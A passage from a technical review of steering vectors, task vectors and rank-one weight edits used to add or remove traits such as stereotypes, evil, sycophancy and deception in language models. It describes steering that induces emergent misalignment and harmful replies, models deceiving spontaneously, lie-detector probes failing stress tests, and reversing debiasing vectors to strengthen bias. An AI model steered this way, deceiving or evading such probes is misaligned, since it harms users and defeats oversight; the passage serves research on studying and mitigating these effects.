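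Xu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. The preference and utility curves had much the same shape for all three methods. Preference rose roughly linearly at low strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength, fell in both directions, and then also levelled off.

Their explanation is that activations normally stay within a region that later layers can handle, and a strong intervention pushes them out of it. They model this with a factor

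D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

which is highest at m₀ and falls as the activation leaves the region. Utility is a constant multiple of D plus an offset. Preference has the form (km + c)D(m) + d, so it grows with m until D takes over. If m₀ is close to zero, the benefit at low strengths grows in proportion to m and the loss of utility in proportion to m². The Taylor expansion for subtracting a task vector gave the same pattern.

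The fitted curves usually explain more than 95% of the variation, but the preference curve could fit many smooth shapes even if the explanation were wrong. It has nine adjustable numbers, including separate values of D's m₀, L and p for positive and negative strengths. A better test would be to estimate D from utility alone and use it to predict where preference stops rising.

### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

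Changing the bias parameter is the simplest conversion, but Perin and colleagues wanted to edit the weight matrix, which is where most of a task vector lies. They start with a difference-of-means vector **v**, scaled to length 1, and look for an edit of the form **vq**ᵀ. For an input **h**, this edit changes the layer's output by (**q**·**h**)**v**. The change is always along the steering direction, and **q** determines its size for each input.

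To choose **q**, they use the singular value decomposition of W, which breaks the matrix into simple parts:

W = Σ σᵢ**u**ᵢ**r**ᵢᵀ

Each part takes the component of the input along **r**ᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and outputs the result along **u**ᵢ. The **r**ᵢ are perpendicular and have length 1. If **μ** is the average input to the layer, then

**q** = Σ sign(**μ**·**r**ᵢ) σᵢ**r**ᵢ

and the edited matrix is W + α**vq**ᵀ. The edit thus responds most to the inputs that W already amplifies, and the signs make all the parts push the same way on the average input.

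The first of the construction's three properties is that the edit has the same norm as W, measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries. Because **v** has length 1, the edit's norm is the length of **q**, which is √(Σσᵢ²), the norm of W. α therefore measures the size of the edit relative to the layer.

Perin and colleagues chose values of α between 0.03 and 0.05. Even these small values can produce a strong edit, because the edit puts all of its norm into one direction, while a weight matrix usually spreads its norm over many. If a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W had equal singular values, its norm would be 64 times each of them, and an edit with α = 0.04 would be about 2.6 times as strong in its own direction as W is in any direction.

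Next, the edit pushes the average input in the steering direction:

**vq**ᵀ**μ** = (Σ σᵢ|**μ**·**r**ᵢ|)**v**

The sum cannot be negative, and it is zero only if W**μ** is zero.

The edit is also linear in the steering vector. With W and **μ** fixed, **q** does not depend on **v**, so reversing **v** reverses the edit, and adding two vectors adds their edits, as with task vectors. In practice the rule for sums is only approximate, because Perin and colleagues estimate **μ** separately for each trait. The rule also applies only to the weights, so whether the resulting behaviours add up has to be tested.

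These three properties do not determine the edit uniquely. Setting **q** to the average input, rescaled to the norm of W, would also satisfy them and would push the average input slightly further. The decomposition is therefore a design choice that needs experimental support.

### A worked example

Let W be the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, let the average input be **μ** = (2, −1), and let the steering direction be **v** = (0, 1). The singular values of W are 3 and 1, with input directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average input is positive along (1, 0) and negative along (0, 1), so **q** = (3, −1). The edit has rows (0, 0) and (3, −1), and its norm is √10, equal to the norm of W.

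With α = 1, the edit adds (0, 7) to the output for the average input, since 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 7. For the input (−2, 1), it adds (0, −7), which shifts the output the wrong way, whereas a constant steering vector adds the same vector for every input.

How often this happens in a real model depends on how widely the inputs vary. If **q**·**h** follows a normal distribution whose mean equals its standard deviation, the edit pushes 16% of inputs the wrong way. If the mean is twice the standard deviation, the share falls to 2.3%. Researchers can measure this share by recording **q**·**h** on ordinary text. They should also measure it separately for each social group, since an edit meant to reduce a stereotype could increase it for a group whose sentences are unusual.

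A weight edit's dependence on the input can also be an advantage. Perin and colleagues found that their edit gave a better trade-off between controlling the trait and preserving the model's abilities than constant steering at the same layer. Input dependence is a more likely explanation than the one they suggest, which is that the intervention is encoded in the weights. A constant vector stored in the bias parameter is also in the weights, and it behaves exactly like steering.

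### How Steer2Edit differs

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, also turn a steering vector into rank-one edits, but they edit single attention heads and MLP neurons and leave many of them alone. For each component with weights W, they set the output direction to **v**, then choose the input direction so that the edit is strongest on inputs for which the component already writes strongly along **v**, in either direction. The solution is Wᵀ**v**, scaled to length 1. The edit is therefore

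ΔW = (λ / ‖Wᵀ**v**‖) **vv**ᵀW

This is the scaled correction from the table above, with a separate strength for each component. Steer2Edit strengthens or weakens existing connections to the steering direction, whereas Training-Free Task Vectors can create new ones.

The strength depends on how well the component's average output matches the steering direction, g = cos(**v**, W**μ**):

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρa, 0) / (ρ(1 − a))

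Here ρ limits the total amount of editing, and a controls how many components go unedited. With ρ = 0.5 and a = 0.2, a component with g = 0.08 gets no edit, and one with g = 0.3 gets λ = 0.5.

In the worked example, W**μ** = (6, −1), so g = −0.16. With the same settings, λ is also about −0.16, and the edit has rows (0, 0) and (0, −0.16). The edit weakens the component's existing link to **v** because that link, on average, opposes the steering direction. The table compares what the three methods add to the second output component.

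| Input | Constant vector | Training-Free Task Vectors | Steer2Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1), the average | 7 | 7 | 0.16 |
| (−2, 1) | 7 | −7 | −0.16 |
| (2, 1) | 7 | 5 | −0.16 |
| (1, 3) | 7 | 0 | −0.48 |

The signs can be compared across methods, but the sizes cannot, because each method has its own strength setting. Both weight edits push the average input in the right direction and some other inputs in the wrong direction. They differ on (2, 1) because the original W sends the first input component only to the first output. Steer2Edit does not use that component, while Training-Free Task Vectors relies on it heavily because W amplifies it most.

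The better edit for reducing bias depends on where the bias comes from. If a few heads write the stereotype into the residual stream, weakening them is a more natural correction than adding an opposing signal elsewhere. If no component is closely related to the steering direction, Steer2Edit can do little to reduce the bias.

### From a fine-tuned model back to a steering vector

To convert a weight change into a steering vector, one runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and subtracts the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at a given layer. Adila and colleagues call the difference for each individual activation an oracle, because adding it to the original model's activation gives exactly the fine-tuned one. Averaging these differences over many tokens and prompts gives a steering vector.

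A single edited layer shows what the average leaves out. If the layer's inputs have mean **μ**, the difference in its output is

ΔW**h** + Δ**b** = (ΔW**μ** + Δ**b**) + ΔW(**h** − **μ**)

The first bracket is the same for every input, while the last term depends on the input and averages to zero, so the average recovers the first bracket. Converting a steering vector into a Training-Free Task Vector and then averaging its effect gives back the original direction, provided the prompts have the same mean input. Converting a fine-tuned ΔW into a steering vector and back does not recover the original ΔW.

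For stereotypes, the important part of the change may be the part that averages to zero. In the earlier example, the nurse had a component of 4 along the gender direction and the carpenter −2. Suppose fine-tuning on stereotypes doubles each one's distance from their mean of 1, so that the nurse moves to 7 and the carpenter to −5. The changes of +3 and −3 average to zero, so the steering vector has no component along the gender direction, even though the fine-tuned model is much more stereotyped.

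One remedy is to take the principal component of the differences instead of their average, as *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) does with LoRA models. The principal component would recover the gender direction here if it were computed without subtracting the mean. But adding it as a constant would still move both occupations the same way, so reproducing the stereotype would require a correction scaled differently for each occupation.

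Averaging works better when fine-tuning shifts activations in a similar direction on all prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on narrow datasets such as risky financial advice. The shifts on unrelated questions had moderate to high similarity to those on the training prompts. But at the last token of the prompt, the similarity was greater for questions whose activations had already overlapped more with those of the training prompts. So the shift has a common part, which an average can capture, and a part that depends on the prompt.

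### Reproducing broad misalignment with a steering vector

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) applied this conversion to a side effect discovered by Betley and colleagues, in which training on insecure code makes a model behave harmfully in other areas. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on the insecure code with LoRA, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 6,000 coding requests without the answers. They averaged the difference in activations over each prompt's tokens and then over the prompts. They multiplied the resulting vectors by three and added them to the original model's activations at layers 22 to 25 while it read a new prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its reply.

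They repeated the experiment with five other models, using different layers for some of them, and tested all six on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The table gives the percentage of replies that a judge model rated both harmful and coherent.

| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
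| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

For every model, steering the original version with the vector from coding prompts made it more harmful than the fine-tuned version. The steered replies also contained less irrelevant code. The vector therefore transfers general harmfulness better than the coding habit, perhaps partly because steering stops after three tokens.

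Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not have a comparable effect. This is a much better control than a random vector, provided the secure and insecure vectors had similar lengths, because it means the effect is unlikely to come from fine-tuning on code in general.

However, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI measure something narrower than broad misalignment. They consist of requests that a safe model should refuse, whereas Betley and colleagues were mainly interested in harmful answers to ordinary questions. The vector may therefore work largely by weakening refusal.

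Steering also exaggerates what fine-tuning did. Llama's fine-tuned model was slightly less harmful than the original on StrongREJECT, yet its steering vector raised the rate to 20.5%. In Qwen3.5-27B, the vectors at a strength of 1 produced harmful replies only 0.3% of the time, far below the fine-tuned model's 19.8%. The rate rose to 37.4% at a strength of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where only 4 of 313 replies were coherent. (At a strength of 3, this series gives 12.8%, not the 23.3% in the table, so the results are sensitive to the exact settings or vary between runs.)

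Adding similar vectors at four consecutive layers with a strength of 1 produces about four times the average shift, because each vector is the full difference in the residual stream at its layer and the stream also carries what earlier layers added. A strength of 3 produces about twelve times the average shift. The experiment shows that a constant vector can cause this behaviour in the original model, but not that fine-tuning causes it through the same constant shift.

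Obtaining a steering vector this way still requires the harmful fine-tuned model. Models trained for one pass over the data yielded vectors with a weaker effect than models trained for three. But unlike the task vector, the steering vector lies in the same space as a difference of means from the original model, so researchers can measure the cosine similarity between the two.

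## What data and what existing behaviour each estimate needs

A difference of means taken from the original model needs examples of the harmful behaviour, but no harmful fine-tuned copy. The table lists what each estimate starts from and what the original model must already do.

| Estimate | Starting material | What the original model must do | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | Biased text from any source | Nothing, because training teaches the behaviour | Weights, and hardware for training |
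| Probe or difference of means, on existing text | Biased and neutral text, with labels | Read the text | Activations |
| Difference of means, on the model's own replies | Prompts for and against the behaviour, and a judge to filter the replies | Show the behaviour when told to | Activations |
| Vector weighted by output probabilities | Unlabelled prompts and a list of words for each group | Show the bias in its choice of the next word | Activations and output probabilities |
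| Vector from listed bias rules | Unlabelled questions and a list of rules | Read answers that follow the rules | Activations |
| Vector from the model's mistakes | Questions with an answer key | Give biased answers to some of them | Activations |

All six also need a scale or steering strength, and the activation methods need a choice of layer. Searching for these settings can take longer than computing the vector. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered two open models with directions for 53 traits, such as empathy and hyperbole. Trying five layers and six strengths took 3 to 13 hours per trait on one GPU.

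Both methods need access to the model's weights. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o without that access, but nobody outside OpenAI could have calculated the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights or read the model's activations.

Training-free methods take no gradient step that rewards harmful output, but the rest of the procedure can still have a harmful objective. Perin and colleagues prompted each model to show a trait such as evil, and a second model filtered out replies that were incoherent or did not fit the intended behaviour. To test whether their edit could add the trait, they chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept coherence at 70 out of 100 or above. For evil, this means searching for the most evil model that still writes coherently, although the search adjusts a few settings rather than billions of weights.

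### Three kinds of starting behaviour

Every method in the table can work if the model sometimes shows the bias without being instructed to and sometimes answers without it. Whether the bias appears may depend on the prompt. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B on stereotypes that link Black people with guilt, weapons and negative traits. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with such a link, and implicit prompts asked it to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The safety-trained version agreed with the stereotype 8% of the time but made the stereotyped match 91% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. The version without safety training agreed 50% of the time and made the stereotyped match 64% of the time.

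A contrast set built from direct questions would have contained almost no biased answers from the safety-trained model, and it might also have produced the wrong vector. Sun and colleagues found that safety training led a smaller Llama 3 model to treat "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts mainly as colours. When they replaced the activations of those two words with activations from a text explicitly about race, the biased matches fell from 97% to 71%. Subtracting a race direction to debias the model could therefore make this bias worse.

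Other behaviours appear only when someone asks for them. Perin and colleagues tested an unedited Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary prompts, and it scored 4 out of 100 for sycophancy and 0 for evil. In their suppression tests, the same model scored 92 and 95 before editing, so those tests must have used prompts that called for the trait. The large reductions they report are evidence that the edit can override an instruction, which is different from removing a tendency the model has without one.

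Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, need a different kind of prompt. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses a description of a character as the prompt and lets the model continue the text. A vector for evil obtained this way raised the evil score by 7 to 22 points from a baseline of about 2, depending on whether the test text was a description, a dialogue or a narrative. A vector obtained from dialogue had a slightly smaller effect.

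A vector is hardest to estimate when the model will not show the behaviour even when told to. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples of evil replies, so Zeng and colleagues had nothing to average. They did no training themselves, but took the vector from a publicly available variant that had been fine-tuned to ignore consent and honesty, so the estimate still depended on a harmful fine-tuned model. Adding the vector to the original model raised its evil score to as high as 62 out of 100, though individual replies varied widely, and the model sometimes noted in its written reasoning that it was moving towards an evil reply and changed course.

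Using existing text avoids refusals, because the model only has to read it. However, the resulting direction may represent recognising a stereotype more than producing one, and refusals can still interfere with testing it. *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) reports that a safety-trained model with added bias vectors refused to complete sentences it would otherwise have finished, and produced biased text only once its refusals had also been weakened. A vector's failure to increase bias in a steering test therefore does not prove that the vector is wrong.

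Fine-tuning has an advantage with behaviours that a model resists. In Perin and colleagues' Llama experiments, adding a task vector raised the evil score to 96, compared with 63 for the training-free edit. For sycophancy, which models show more readily, the training-free edit did slightly better. Estimating a bias vector is less pressing when the model cannot show the bias, because there is no bias to remove.

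### Whether role-play gives the direction of the spontaneous bias

Researchers often rely on instructed behaviour because spontaneous examples are scarce. A model told to be biased is also following an instruction and playing a role, so a difference of means will include the effects of both along with the bias. Still, the model probably uses some of the same internal mechanisms as in spontaneous bias, because it has to produce the same kind of text.

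Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested both possibilities for deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt gave the model a fact and a question about it. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the spontaneous set, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction, and a judge model labelled the replies honest or deceptive. The judge agreed with a human on 85% of ratings for fabrication and 82% for omission.

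Averaged over the reply, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.01 by chance. Suppose each direction, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a part common to both settings and a part specific to its own, and that the common part and the two specific parts are all perpendicular to one another. A cosine of 0.5 would then mean that the common part makes up half of each direction's squared length.

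Steering transferred well. Subtracting the instructed direction lowered the score for spontaneous omission from 50 to 17, compared with 14 for the spontaneous direction. For fabrication, it made 97% of deceptive replies honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random vectors. The first two percentages are consistent with 28 and 25 replies out of 29, so the difference between the two directions could easily be chance, but both clearly beat the random vectors.

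Detection transferred less well. Luikham trained probes to classify replies as fabrications, omissions or honest answers. Probes trained on instructed replies correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but nearly all the honest replies. Probes trained on spontaneous replies correctly classified at least 92% of each class in the instructed set. A simpler probe, trained on instructed replies to separate only honest from deceptive ones, reached 89% on spontaneous replies, but it had to be trained on the last token of the prompt.

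von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, provide a reason to expect such failures. They took eight probes for truth or deception from earlier work and tested them on data where truth no longer went along with its usual companions. In one test, the model had to add two numbers and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer used the wrong brackets, while the incorrect one followed the instruction. Other tests made the false answer more likely, or had the model play a character who privately believed something false. Every one of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three after von Klinski and colleagues included answers in its training data for which truth and obedience pointed in opposite directions. The confound is therefore avoidable, though a contrast set in which the only difference is "be biased" or "be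 fair" cannot avoid it.

Role-play may also leave what the model internally represents as true mostly unchanged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used probes to measure how strongly the model represented the figures' beliefs as true, testing beliefs now known to be false. On a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one, fine-tuning the model to play the characters moved these claims by only 0.05. The harmful fine-tuning that causes broad misalignment moved false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the role-playing model stood by its false claims 14% of the time, and the misaligned model did so 56% of the time.

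This is the best evidence that similar text can come from different internal states. It is less clear how far this evidence applies to stereotypes, because a model can assume that nurses are women without representing any false statement as true.

However, a steering vector may not need to match the spontaneous behaviour. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) reduced sycophancy with ready-made vectors for playing a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, all made without examples of sycophancy. On average, these vectors achieved 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B, even though they were nearly perpendicular to it. The Qwen result is weaker evidence because random vectors also reduced sycophancy there, and the role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations better. In Gemma, random vectors had almost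 no effect. Kelkar and colleagues still needed questions about sycophancy to choose the steering strength.

Instructed examples are a reasonable starting point for estimating a vector that will be tested on spontaneous behaviour, but a poor basis for a detector or for a claim about how the model represents its own bias.

### Estimates that need fewer labels

Cyberey and colleagues avoid both instructions and human labels by using the model's own bias as the label. With s again the probability of female words minus that of male words, and **h̄**₀ the average activation on neutral prompts, the female side of the vector is

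**v**_F = Σ s(**h** − **h̄**₀) / Σ s

summed over the prompts that lean female, so strongly female predictions count for more. The male side uses the same formula on the prompts that lean male. The method scales each side to length 1 and subtracts the male side from the female one.

The same scores help to choose the layer. On a separate set of prompts, Cyberey and colleagues check whether each activation's component along the vector has the same sign as s. They choose the layer with the smallest value of

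√(average of e·s²)

where e is 1 if the signs differ and 0 if they agree. This avoids a steering run for every layer. They also found that the components tracked s more closely than those from an ordinary difference of means in six of eight models. In Qwen-7B, for example, the correlation was 0.88 and not 0.69.

A high correlation does not reliably predict successful debiasing, despite suggestions that it does, so a steering test is still necessary. Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1 8B both had a correlation of 0.98, but removing the direction left a bias score of 0.02 in Mistral Nemo and 0.32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

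The method also requires a model that shows the bias in its next word. If the model refuses to answer or gives men and women equal probabilities, the method puts every prompt in the neutral group. The method needs no labels, but researchers still have to choose the text it uses. To extend it to race, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses sentences in White Mainstream English and African American Language, so its race vector may partly represent dialect.

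SteerFair, a different method from FairSteer, replaces labelled examples with a list of rules. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Bias in Latent Space*, designed it for models that favour an answer because of its position. With two options, the rules are "always choose the first" and "always choose the last". They then proceeded as follows:

1. Take unlabelled yes/no questions, each in two versions with the options in opposite orders.
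2. Attach the answer that each rule would give. The first option is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, so the rule doesn't coincide with either word.
3. Record the output of every attention head at the last token, and take the first principal component for each rule.
4. Make the resulting directions perpendicular to one another, average them, and subtract the average while the model answers new questions.

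SteerFair needs no biased behaviour from the model, because the researcher supplies the biased answers. Adila and colleagues tested it on three models that answer questions about images, with three datasets, and measured how much accuracy varied when the order of the options changed. Accuracy varied less with SteerFair than with a supervised method using 100 labels in seven of the nine comparisons. When the supervised method used 500 labels, accuracy varied less with SteerFair in four.

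A model can vary less without getting better. InstructBLIP became almost perfectly consistent on one set of yes/no questions, but its accuracy was 50.3%, about the same as guessing. The averaging step is also fragile because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing one of two perpendicular directions turns their average by 90 degrees. For social bias, a bigger obstacle is that someone has to be able to write the rule down. "Choose the first option" covers every question, but a rule such as "assume the nurse is a woman" covers only the stereotypes that the researcher has thought of.

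Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, still use labelled data but automate everything else. They run the model on a dataset with an answer key and collect the questions it gets wrong. In their most direct version, the vector is the average activation on those questions with the right answer attached, minus the average with the model's chosen answer attached. Software then uses held-out questions to search for the layer and steering strength. The process takes about 100 seconds.

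In three models, the best version of the method raised accuracy by an average of 10.1% on ten kinds of social bias and by 34.8% on truthfulness and sycophancy, but it did not reliably help with science knowledge or logical reasoning questions. The vectors for truthfulness and sycophancy also substantially lowered scores on a general exam. Because the vector comes from the model's own errors, it targets spontaneous behaviour, but it cannot be computed for a model that makes no errors. The bias questions come from BBQ, so part of the vector's effect may be to make the model answer "can't tell" more often, as other BBQ vectors seem to do.

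### BiasGym, which trains a single token

In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) take an approach between the two routes, training a bias into a model but only into one new word. They had another model write 500 short paragraphs that express one stereotype about an invented country, for example that its people are always late. They then added a token for the country to the target model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors the model uses to read and write that token, which are about 8,000 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B.

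The trained token reliably makes the model produce the stereotype, which makes two ways of reducing it possible. One is to find the attention heads that push the model towards the biased answer when the token is present, and switch them off. The other is to steer the model with the difference between the mean activations for 500 biased paragraphs and 500 unbiased counterparts, at the layer where a linear probe separates them best. Islam and colleagues tested both methods on real countries, and a judge model rated each reply from 0 (no stereotype) to 3. Both methods also used a prompt that warns the model against stereotypes, so the fair comparison is with that prompt alone.

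| Model | Original | Prompt alone | Prompt and steering | Prompt and heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.49 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.34 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.15 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Steering lowered the rating by 0.15 to 0.31 beyond what the prompt achieved and left MMLU scores unchanged. Switching off heads lowered MMLU scores by up to five points.

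It is unclear how much the trained token contributes. Islam and colleagues also tried the method without it for the attention heads. The token helped a lot in Llama 3.2 3B (0.38 compared with 0.71), made little difference in three models and gave slightly worse results in Llama 3.1 8B. They report no such comparison for steering. FairSteer did about as well without any trained token on stereotypes that the vectors were not built for. A plain difference of means on the same paragraphs, with an ordinary phrase such as "Country X" in place of the token, would show whether training the token is worthwhile.

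### What can go wrong with each route

The main danger of a fine-tuned copy is that it learns more than the bias. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B, a vision-language model, on about 1,500 racially stereotyped conversations about photographs of faces. When they tested it with questions about unrelated pictures, its misalignment score rose from 1 to 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, based on a judge's rating of the worst of three answers to each question. The score reached 41 on unrelated questions without pictures, so a text-only test would have missed much of the damage.

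The reported score was 39 when only a tenth of the training data was harmful. This figure matches the one for a different experiment with a smaller LoRA update to two decimal places, so it may be a copying error. Retraining on harmless answers reduced the misalignment more than steering did, but neither removed it completely.

One precaution is to describe the trait in the training prompts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites several studies in which this made the trait less likely to appear in other contexts. Similarly, Betley and colleagues saw no broad misalignment when users in the training data had asked for insecure code. But a task vector from such a model may represent the trait as a response to an instruction, which is the same problem as with role-play.

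BiasGym limits the danger by tying the stereotype to a token that no ordinary text contains. Deleting the token's vectors restores the original model exactly. Islam and colleagues still chose not to release the biased models.

A steering vector avoids the fine-tuning run and any unintended behaviour the model may learn from it. The vector takes up less than 10 kilobytes, compared with about 50 megabytes for a typical LoRA update of a 7-billion-parameter model. A developer can switch it on for one request and off for the next, but a LoRA update is also easy to remove, so reversibility is a limited advantage.

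The vector is just as easy to misuse, because reversing its sign makes it add the behaviour it was meant to remove. This takes no training data, little expertise and no more computing power than running the model. For example, anyone could use a published vector for removing stereotypes from an open model to strengthen them instead. Zeng and colleagues withheld their evil vector and the examples used to estimate it for this reason.

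## How repeatable and how unique activation directions are

Repeating an estimate with new examples gives a slightly different vector, and the difference shrinks as the contrast set grows. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun measured how quickly it shrinks, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each behaviour, Braun computed a difference of means from 500 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair showing the behaviour and the other not, then recomputed it from random subsets of those pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity to the 500-pair vector was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

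These figures flatter the method, because each subset is also part of the 500-pair vector. Let **s** be the average difference over unlimited examples, and let r be the variance of the individual differences around it, summed over all components and divided by ‖**s**‖². For a subset of n pairs and the full 500, the expected cosine is roughly

√((1 + r/500) / (1 + r/n))

whereas for two separate sets of n pairs it is roughly

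1 / (1 + r/n)

A cosine of 0.95 at n = 150 implies an r of about 24, so directions estimated from two separate sets of 150 pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.86, still far above the chance level of 0.016.

Braun's data on vector lengths suggest a similar range. Individual differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes their average shorter. A typical individual difference was about twice as long as the average for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest.

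| Typical difference ÷ average | r | Cosine of one difference with the average | Cosine between two separate sets of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 24 | 0.20 | 0.86 |

New examples from the same dataset still share its style and format. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) describes a harder test, which compares emotion directions in a speech model computed from two sets of recordings by different speakers. The two directions for anger had a cosine of only 0.65, slightly above the 0.60 between anger and surprise. Sadness was much more distinct: the cosine between its two directions was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion. The equivalent test for stereotypes would use sentences by different authors or from different benchmarks.

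### Inputs that steer backwards

In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors worked well for some of these behaviours and poorly for others, and that the vectors pushed the model the wrong way on some inputs. To explain why, Braun measured how much steering changed the model's raw score (logit) for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer on each test question. Adding the vector made the behaviour less likely for about a third of all questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and one would expect 50% from a vector with no consistent effect.

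The best explanation Braun found was directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual activation differences and the steering vector. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering shifted the answer in the opposite direction to the one intended.

Part of the link with effect size is mechanical, because Braun did not scale the vectors to length 1. Averaging vectors that disagree gives a shorter vector, so behaviours with low agreement also received a weaker push. The link with backward inputs is better evidence because, for small pushes, the vector's length changes the size of the effect on each input but not its sign.

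Agreement between difference vectors may predict which behaviours can be steered without predicting which inputs can. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) measured the steering strength at which a concept first appeared in the reply to each prompt. Prompts with more similar difference vectors did not need more similar strengths (r = −0.034).

A constant vector also shifts every token's activation by the same amount, while a prompt's effect varies by token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B write sycophantic replies on instruction, then compared the activations on each reply with and without the instruction. The instruction shifted some tokens strongly and left others almost unchanged, so a difference of means over whole replies can be perfectly repeatable and still be the wrong size for most tokens. Heyman and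 Vandeputte then trained a small module to calculate a separate steering strength from each activation, and it outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks.

### Whether separation predicts success

Braun also tested whether steering works better when the activations for the two kinds of answer are further apart along the steering direction. The measure was

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

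where m₊ and m₋ are the two averages along that direction and s₊ and s₋ the standard deviations. Behaviours with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer backward inputs.

Bas and Novak (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, writing styles and imitations of famous people. The correlation between separation and steering success was −0.045. With only 50 behaviours, this is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.32 and 0.24, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely.

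Braun divided the distance between the averages by the spread, and Bas and Novak did not, which may explain part of the conflict. It can't explain all of it, because the raw distance also tracked steering success in Braun's data. Individual differences were at least as long for the easily steered behaviours as for the hardest ones, and they cancelled less when averaged, so the two averages must have been at least about twice as far apart.

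Bas and Novak also don't make clear how they measured separation. They describe it as a distance between activations, but when they explain their statistics they refer to a difference in trait expression between the positive and negative examples. If they used judged trait scores, their result is about how strongly the example texts differ and does not contradict Braun's.

The most plausible explanation is the difference in scoring. Braun measured a change in preference between two fixed answers. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 rate free text from 0 to 100 for the trait and averaged the ratings, which depend on much more than the direction. Steering scored 90.8 for personality traits but 51.4 for public figures, whereas telling the model whom to imitate scored 89.1. A model could represent Marie Curie very distinctly and still need biographical knowledge to imitate her, which adding a constant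 vector does not supply. Many of the steered replies were also poor, with an average coherence of 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting.

Another study of free text supports this explanation. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and steered the models to mention the cue in their written reasoning. Across four kinds of cue, how well a probe detected this behaviour did not predict how well steering worked. The evidence is limited because the probes were only modestly better than chance.

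A direct test would compute d′ for the 50 behaviours and score the same vectors on multiple-choice questions and free text. Until someone does this, d′ is a reasonable way to screen vectors for multiple-choice tasks, but it cannot replace a steering test on the kind of text the model will write.

### Seven prompt formats, seven directions

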